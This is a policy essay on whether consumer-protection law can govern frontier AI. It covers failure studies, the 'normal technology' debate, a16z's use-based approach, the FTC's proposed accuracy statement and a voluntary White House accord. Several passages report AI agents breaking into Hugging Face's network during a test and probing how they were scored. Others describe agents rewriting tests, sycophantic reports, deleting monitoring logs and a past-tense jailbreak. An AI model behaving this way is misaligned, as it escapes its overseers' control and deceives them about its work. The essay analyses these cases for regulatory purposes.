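These gaps would matter less if advanced AI were less capable than its makers and many of its critics believe. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue that policymakers should first ask whether an AI system works at all. They analysed 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which AI had reportedly failed and caused harm. Some systems had an impossible task, such as judging from a face whether someone is a criminal. Others had design faults, broke down in real use, or could not do what the seller claimed.

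In Michigan, an automated system wrongly accused more than 20,000 people of unemployment fraud. One of them, Brian Russell, went bankrupt, and the state took two years to clear him. Understanding this failure doesn't require a theory about superhuman intelligence.

Raji and colleagues think that critics who focus on all-powerful AI unintentionally repeat the industry's advertising. They call fears of losing control of a highly intelligent AI agent "extremely premature", because an AI has to work before it can work too well. They also write that "where AI doesn't work, suddenly regulatory authority is easy to find." Regulators have to weigh a working product's benefits against its dangers, but a product that doesn't work has few benefits to weigh. The FTC can challenge false claims about the product, and injured people can sue over the defect even if they never bought it.

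This is a strong argument for enforcing consumer law now. The victims are real, the evidence is often simple, and existing agencies can act. Researchers who worry about severe risks have also taken the point seriously. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) reproduced the paper's list of failures in a section on whether AI products do what people expect.

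But Raji and colleagues wrote before ChatGPT came out. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked well enough to break into a real company, so the fear of losing control of an agent now looks less premature. The attack was still a failure in the sense that the agents did something OpenAI had not intended. The paper's list includes missing safety features and vulnerability to attack, so it also covers a chatbot whose weapons safeguards fail when a user rephrases the question.

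Asking whether a product works helps much less when its ability is the danger. A model that excels at finding software flaws may be a very good product for a security firm, but the better it works, the more damage thieves can do if they steal it.

### AI as a normal technology

In 2023, CAIDP cited Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's doubts about GPT-4's exam results. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight Institute, 2025), the two accept that AI will be powerful but argue that ordinary institutions can manage it as they managed earlier technologies.

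They write that races between careless firms are an old problem, which regulators have dealt with in meatpacking, mining, steamboats and aviation. Companies cut corners because other people bore the consequences, and the race ended when standards, inspections or liability shifted those consequences back to the companies. They see the same pattern in self-driving cars, where Waymo had the best safety record and became the market leader, while Cruise fell behind after losing its licence. By this reasoning, the five racing developers need a normal safety rule of the kind governments already know how to write.

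"AI as Normal Technology" argues that a model usually lacks the information to distinguish misuse from legitimate use. When someone asks for a persuasive email, the model has no way to determine whether it is for marketing or fraud. Email filters and browser warnings protect people from fraudulent emails no matter who or what wrote them. Similarly, controls on dangerous biological materials would stop some attackers who never used AI.

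"AI as Normal Technology" calls a catastrophic loss of control "speculative", meaning that further research might show the true risk is zero. It compares the risk to that of an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting Earth, until better measurements settled the question. It also predicts that companies will trust AI gradually. If a robot told to fetch paperclips quickly tried to steal them, its owner would shut it down and redesign it long before giving it control of anything important.

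Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to invest in resilience, the ability to limit damage when something goes wrong. They oppose licences for powerful models and bans on publishing weights, partly because these measures would leave everyone dependent on a few companies and exposed to the same flaws. They would also reject the 2% risk in the earlier example about waiting to publish a model, because they think nobody has a sound basis for such figures.

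According to Stephen Downes, who mostly disagrees with the essay, the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) objects that extraordinary measures restrict people because of harms that have not happened, restrict people who are not directly responsible, and bypass normal government.

None of this means consumer law is enough. Narayanan and Kapoor support transparency requirements, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and they acknowledge that liability is hard to apply when the cause of a harm is uncertain. According to the law review site Jotwell, their argument is aimed at aggressive safety laws and does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

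#### What those who put catastrophe first reply

*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, treats biological weapons as the most concrete catastrophic risk and argues that events are disproving some of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about AI's skill at forecasting and persuasion. The legal scholar Noam Kolt (2024) argues that leading developers face intense pressure to outdo one another and are unlikely to bear the full social cost of the harm they cause. Narayanan and Kapoor would agree that companies need regulation for this reason, so the dispute is largely about how early and how strictly to regulate.

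LawAI expects that institutions able to govern the most powerful AI will take years to build, and concludes that governments must start before such AI exists. The history of safety regulation supports this. New York tightened its fire rules after a 1911 fire killed 146 people at a garment factory. Learning from accidents is already a terrible way to make factories safer, and it would be far worse with AI if the first accident killed millions.

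The July attack gives each side some support. Narayanan and Kapoor expect an AI system to prove itself in minor tasks before anyone gives it access to important ones. Nobody gave OpenAI's agents access to Hugging Face's network. They broke in during a test, when a company is supposed to discover such behaviour safely. But Hugging Face disclosed the attack within days, and society recovered easily, as a resilient system should. That recovery is little evidence of how well anyone would cope with a much more capable attacker.

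The case for resilience is strongest on misuse, because better biological controls and computer security would help even if fears about AI turned out to be exaggerated. It is weakest on internal deployment, where there may be no outside customer to insist that a model be proven before it is used. A consumer agency can fine a company for lying about a safeguard, but it cannot build most of the defences that resilience requires, such as vaccine stockpiles and secure power grids. Narayanan and Kapoor note that many people have long accused governments of spending far too little on preventing pandemics and similar disasters.

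### Do everyday failures warn of severe ones?

Consumer complaints could serve as an early warning of severe failures if those grew out of ordinary ones, and the two do sometimes share a cause. Developers often train models to produce answers that people rate highly, which are not always true. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, this kind of feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were right without making the answers right more often.

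A chatbot that flatters an ordinary user may agree with a bad medical decision. Researchers found that models trained to sound warmer had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher, with errors that included unsafe medical advice, though their scores on standard tests barely changed. A powerful agent with the same weakness could give its supervisor a convincing report that hides a serious problem. The states' complaints about ChatGPT's flattery are therefore relevant to supervising powerful agents as well as to protecting vulnerable users.

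Cheating on tests is another shared weakness. A customer who asks a coding agent to fix a program might find that it has rewritten the test so that the broken program passes. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were apparently trying to find out how their test was scored. In both cases, the agent pursues a good score instead of doing the task. A consumer group that collected 200 complaints about rewritten tests would therefore have useful evidence about a much bigger danger.

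Weak safeguards can also allow harm on very different scales. Bengio and colleagues report that people have got past a model's refusals by putting a harmful request in the past tense. A trick like that might get a toy to tell a child how to light a match, or a chatbot to help with a dangerous pathogen. Developers usually add stronger protection against weapons requests, so a failure in the toy does not prove that the chatbot's safeguards would fail, but it is a good reason to test them.

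Other everyday failures are weak or even misleading evidence about the risk of disasters. A model that invents facts is a poor assistant to both a student and someone making a weapon. As it becomes more reliable, the student has fewer complaints and the attacker gets better help. A regulator that judged danger by the number of complaints might relax as the risk grew.

Some faults produce no warning. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin in a video game, always putting the coin in the same place. The agent seemed to have learned the task perfectly, but when they moved the coin, it ignored it and went to the old spot. During training, nobody could tell whether the agent's goal was to get the coin or to reach that spot, because both led to the same behaviour. Chatbot users could go years without encountering the situation that exposes such a fault. They also wouldn't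 see a plan to steal the model's weights or a race between developers.

Bengio and colleagues say it is unclear whether today's misbehaviour foreshadows a loss of control. A regulator can still make good use of complaints if it sorts them by cause as well as harm. A coding agent that deleted a monitoring log might not have harmed its user, but it would deserve more attention than a chatbot that gave 1,000 people the wrong opening hours for a museum.

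### What the language of risk leaves out

Lawmakers could respond to these gaps by regulating frontier AI as a source of risk, without waiting for a sale or an injury. Margot Kaminski, a law professor at the University of Colorado, sees the appeal of this approach. In Lawfare's *The Developing Law of AI Regulation*, she observes that AI harms are difficult to sue over because they can affect many people at once, are hard to trace to a cause, and may not have happened yet.

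Kaminski (2023) warns in *Regulating the Risks of AI* that the choice to treat harms as risks encourages governments to ask how a company can make a technology safe enough to use, when the better question may be whether anyone should use it. It also gives more weight to harms that officials can count. An agency can estimate how many people a faulty medical device will injure, but it has no good way to measure humiliation or the loss of a fair hearing.

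The AI company Imbue quotes her as calling the present approach "light-touch law", which relies on impact assessments and companies managing their own risks. It largely leaves out lawsuits and individual rights. The EU's Code of Practice has some of this weakness, because it lets developers of the most capable models define their own risk tiers and decide how much risk is acceptable. People who would suffer in a disaster have little say in that decision.

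Kaminski points out that regulators have stronger tools, including licences with conditions, required design features and liability. A government could license a company to use a dangerous model internally only if it let inspectors in, and still allow anyone the model injured to sue. The licence conditions would help protect people no court could yet identify, while someone in Brian Russell's position could sue for compensation for a bankruptcy, which a licence does not provide.

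## Can consumer protection be used to resist stricter AI rules?

Many opponents of stricter AI laws want governments to enforce existing consumer laws. The investors among them say these laws already cover most of the harm AI can do. The Trump administration has gone further by asking the FTC to explain when the FTC Act overrides state AI laws.

### Punish the use, leave the model alone

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in AI startups, has published a detailed version of the investors' argument on its website. *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (Perault, 2025) argues that governments should punish people who use AI to do harm rather than regulate how developers build models.

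He is particularly worried about small companies. A large developer can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to a complicated rule, but a startup can't. If only a few large companies can afford to build models, customers will have less choice.

Perault also thinks existing law is good enough in most cases, because someone who commits fraud with AI has still committed fraud. The law punishes people who attack others with hammers but doesn't tell manufacturers how to make hammers. Similarly, lawmakers left the internet's basic protocols alone but held people responsible for what they did online. He would support new laws only where there is evidence of a risk and the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, including harm to competition.

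This approach works well when a criminal clones someone's voice to steal money, because prosecutors have a victim, a culprit and a familiar offence. The concern about startups is also reasonable, but lawmakers can exempt small companies. California's SB 53, for example, applies its strictest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

The hammer is a poor comparison for a frontier model, because a hammer's danger is obvious and it can hurt only a few people at a time. Lawmakers do regulate how companies make more dangerous tools, such as lawnmowers, because compensation can't undo injuries like a severed foot.

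All of Perault's examples involve punishing someone after the harm is done. The threat of punishment prevents some crimes, but it won't stop a terrorist who expects to die, and no court could compensate everyone hurt in a very large attack. The FTC can sometimes act when injury is likely but hasn't happened yet, but it needs evidence about what a model can do, which developers might not produce or share unless a law requires it.

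The distinction between use and development also doesn't work for the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was still testing its agents, so no customer had misused them. Under Perault's approach, the government could sue OpenAI afterwards but couldn't have required it to isolate the agents properly beforehand.

Even a16z does not rely on existing law for everything. In *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, it asks Congress to protect children and suggests that a federal office test whether models can help with biological or chemical attacks or evade human control. It would also have developers of the more powerful models publish a few facts about each one, including who built it, when they released it and what it is for. The list does not include safety test results.

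The firm is wrong to infer that AI creates no additional cyber risk overall just because it helps attackers and defenders alike. If a model finds the same flaw for both sides on Monday, the attacker can exploit it that day, while a hospital may need weeks to install a fix.

The firm also wants Congress to give enforcers more money, staff and technical expertise. Its whole approach depends on those resources, but the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told Congress in 2025 that he planned to shrink the agency.

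### The order about "truthful outputs"

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which aimed to limit state regulation of AI. It gave the FTC 90 days to explain when the federal ban on deception pre-empts, or overrides, state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models (Moriarty 2026, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*). The FTC published a proposed statement on 1 July 2026, more than three months late.

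The order also created a team at the Justice Department whose only job is to challenge state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

Trump's main example was Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which required companies to guard against discrimination when they used AI for decisions such as hiring and lending. The order claimed the law might make models "produce false results". Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the law. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced it with one based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC said the new version removed many important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have contributed to the change, but Colorado had already postponed the original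 law because of objections within the state.

### How could obeying a state law deceive anyone?

Suppose an employer asks a model to rank 1,000 job applicants by how well they would do the job. The developer has quietly adjusted the scores so that men and women make the shortlist at similar rates, because a state law could make it liable for discriminatory results. Under the proposed statement, the FTC could argue that this is deceptive:

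1. AI companies have told customers, directly or by implication, that their systems try to give the best answer to what the customer asks.
2. The employer therefore expects a ranking based only on how well people would do the job. The FTC cites one developer's finding that consumers accept AI outputs without checking them more than 90% of the time, according to Mondaq's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*.
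3. The adjustment serves a different aim, and nobody has told the employer about it.
4. The ranking affects whom the employer hires, so the difference is material.
5. The developer's reason for making the adjustment doesn't matter. Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026) quotes the FTC as saying that a company's motives for deceiving consumers are "irrelevant".

A developer can avoid the problem by telling customers what it is doing. But Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026) explains that a notice may not be enough if it is buried in the terms of service, or if it is given only once and later advertising contradicts it.

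The FTC's reasoning would apply differently to other cases. The table draws on Arnold & Porter's account and on Mondaq's *The FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy* (2026).

| What happens | Is it deceptive under the proposal? |
|---|---|
| A model invents a court case by mistake | Not by itself |
| A developer understates how often its model invents things | Possibly |
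| A developer secretly trains a model to distort history for political reasons | Yes |
| A developer adjusts hiring scores and clearly tells every customer | Probably not |
| A developer limits a model's answers to prevent cyberattacks | No |

The FTC looks at whether the developer deliberately steered a model's answers towards something the customer did not ask for. It thus rejects CAIDP's 2023 argument that GPT-4's false answers were deceptive in themselves.

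This could affect some safety measures. A model that openly refuses to explain how to make a virus more contagious hasn't misled the person asking. But if a developer trained the model to give deliberately vague answers and let biologists think those were its best answers, the FTC could call that hidden steering. The developer would reduce that risk by telling users that it limits help in this area.

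### Could the statement override state laws?

The FTC Act does not expressly override state AI laws, so the FTC relies on implied pre-emption, under which a federal law can override a state law that conflicts with it. A conflict usually means that nobody can obey both laws or that the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. The FTC (2026) says a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

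A conflict between the laws is hard to prove because a developer can tell customers what it has done. In the hiring example, the developer could satisfy both laws by adjusting the scores as the state requires and telling the employer about the adjustment. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that is often sceptical of regulation, told the FTC that it knew of no state AI law that made obeying both impossible. TechFreedom (2026), a think tank that generally favours light regulation, had written in March that Section 5 by its terms pre-empts no state law. These objections carry extra weight because neither group would normally support strict state rules.

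The FTC could answer that laws like Colorado's obstruct the federal ban on deception even if companies can obey both. Arnold & Porter suggest it might say that these laws push developers into changes too complicated to explain fully to customers. But that argument would support clearer notices at least as much as overriding the state law.

The statement poses little direct threat to SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act, because both mainly require developers to publish or report information about risks and don't specify how a model must answer. Employment laws are more exposed. Mondaq mentions civil-rights laws in Illinois and California that also apply to discrimination by AI.

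#### What the commenters objected to

Comments on the proposal closed on 31 July. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organisations asked the FTC to withdraw it. The digital-rights group EFF (2026) also asked for its withdrawal, arguing that the FTC would violate the First Amendment by deciding which AI outputs were accurate enough. EFF also warned that vague rules would let officials informally pressure developers.

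Arnold & Porter expect the FTC to reply that it is only policing misleading commercial claims, which the First Amendment does not protect. This would be a good reply in a case like Workado's, where the company advertised a specific accuracy figure. It would be much weaker if the FTC inferred a promise of objectivity from a company's general marketing and then had to decide whether an answer about history was objective.

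The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* disputes the idea that correcting bias makes a model less accurate. Suppose the hiring model learned from the decisions of managers who had often passed over capable women. Its original scores would predict whom those managers would have promoted, and adjusting the scores might better predict who would do the job well. In other cases, an adjustment could make the predictions worse. To find out, the FTC would have to decide what counts as doing the job well and then test the particular model.

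The FTC does not appear to have finalized the statement by early December. Broadband Breakfast still called it a proposal on 29 November. Even a final version would not be a binding regulation, and a judge would decide whether a state law was preempted. The statement could still influence state legislators who don't want to defend a new law in court.

### Existing enforcers and a voluntary accord

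The administration has also answered calls for new federal rules by pointing to existing enforcers. The Indian Express reports that Trump wrote in September 2026 that he would "only encourage AI" and that the Justice Department and other law-enforcement bodies would "rein things in if we have to". CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that Jay Clayton, who leads Trump's Super Intelligence Force, said in October that the government would deal with AI wrongdoing through the FTC or the Justice Department. Ferguson leads the force's committee on law enforcement.

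On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is one page long. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI agreed to four layers of checks, as Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes:

- controls during training and deployment that monitor cyber, biological and chemical risks and stop models from getting into other people's systems
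- an internal team that makes sure those controls work and fixes them if they don't
- outside auditors who check the controls independently
- an independent committee of the board that reads the audits and makes the company fix problems

These are sensible precautions, and the first could have prevented the July attack if OpenAI had carried it out well. Unlike much of consumer law, they also cover models that nobody has bought. But Baker Botts found no formal enforcement mechanism in the accord, and Trump called it only "morally binding". A company that skipped an audit would break the accord, but that alone would not violate any law.

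Consumer law might give the accord some force. If a signatory told customers that independent auditors had checked its models when it had never hired any, the FTC could treat that as deception. The FTC would find it much harder to challenge a poor audit, because the accord doesn't seem to set a standard for how thorough an audit must be. If customers had never heard of the accord, the FTC would also have difficulty proving that the broken promise mattered to them.

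The administration has not ruled out all new duties. Clayton indicated in October that the Super Intelligence Force was considering requiring AI developers to report incidents, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) reports that in June Trump had also ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release.

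Democrats such as Representative Lori Trahan object that Congress has given the task force no lasting authority (Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*). Trump could dissolve it or change its policy without a vote.

### When the companies ask for rules

Some of the companies that signed the accord have also asked for binding rules. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety regulation on 9 September 2026, according to Reuters. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025 before California passed it. A year earlier, however, it asked California to weaken SB 1047 by focusing more on companies that cause disasters and much less on enforcement before any harm occurs, a position closer to a16z's.

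Ferguson doubts the companies are sincere. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that he questioned why they want more safety rules while seeking exemptions from competition law so they can agree to limit AI development. He has also warned that large companies could use safety rules as a "moat" to keep out competitors.

His suspicion is reasonable, because an agreement between rivals to slow down could also protect their profits. But companies that fear a race have an honest reason to ask for both a law and an exemption, since either could let them all slow down together. Congress could reduce the risk of shielding large companies from competition by exempting small developers and letting a public agency set the terms of any delay. Opponents of regulation also have money at stake, including a16z, whose startups would spend less on compliance if the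 rules were looser.

A binding national law may be no stricter than what states already require. The FRONTIER Act, a bill by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, would stop states from imposing new risk transparency, outside audit and incident reporting duties on developers. States could still enforce their general laws, including consumer protection laws. This is close to a16z's recommendation that Congress regulate how companies build models and states punish harmful uses. A state worried about a developer's secret tests could sue over false claims but could not pass a new law requiring an audit.

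In November, Trahan proposed making the federal rules a minimum, so that states could keep laws with stronger protections. The change would matter a great deal if Congress settled for weak rules. Democrats take control of the House in January, which improves the proposal's chances there.

### The same law under different leaders

Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, also urges officials to use existing law against the AI giants, in an opinion article presented in *Former federal regulator says existing laws already apply to AI* (Aslam, Jarenwattananon and Summers, 2026). Enforcing existing laws doesn't preclude passing new ones, but an administration can present enforcement as a reason not to pass them.

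Ferguson's record shows how much discretion Section 5 allows. Zweifel-Keegan recalls in *A view from DC* that Ferguson dissented in 2024 when Khan's FTC punished Rytr over its writing tool, warning against penalising a developer because other people might misuse a general-purpose product. The FTC cancelled that order after he became chairman. He is now investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' behaviour. These positions can be consistent, because OpenAI ran the July test itself, whereas any fake reviews would have come from Rytr's customers. But which cases the FTC pursues still depends heavily on who is in charge.

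Views about free speech can also change with the FTC's leadership. In 2023, when Khan's FTC asked OpenAI about false statements, the Republican senator Ted Cruz accused the agency of moving towards policing speech. In 2026, an FTC with only Republican members voted 2–0 to seek comments on a plan that could lead it to judge whether an AI's answers are ideologically distorted.

A future FTC could apply the same plan very differently. If hidden steering is deceptive, the theory could cover a chatbot secretly trained to keep lonely teenagers talking, one that recommends products because their makers paid, or one trained to favour its developer's political interests. Ferguson's FTC chose examples about ideology and state law, but its reasoning about what customers expect is much broader.

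The president now has more control over these choices. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court overturned a 1935 precedent and ruled that he can remove FTC commissioners without giving a reason. According to Legal 500's *FTC's Changing Model Raises Questions About Its Mission* (2026), Ferguson has called this power necessary for democratic accountability. Voters can hold a president responsible for what the FTC does, but developers and the public may find it harder to predict how the agency will read the law after the next election. Without Congress changing Section 5, a president who wanted stricter oversight could appoint commissioners to withdraw the accuracy proposal and pursue OpenAI over its agents, while one who wanted less could have them finish the proposal and close the investigation.
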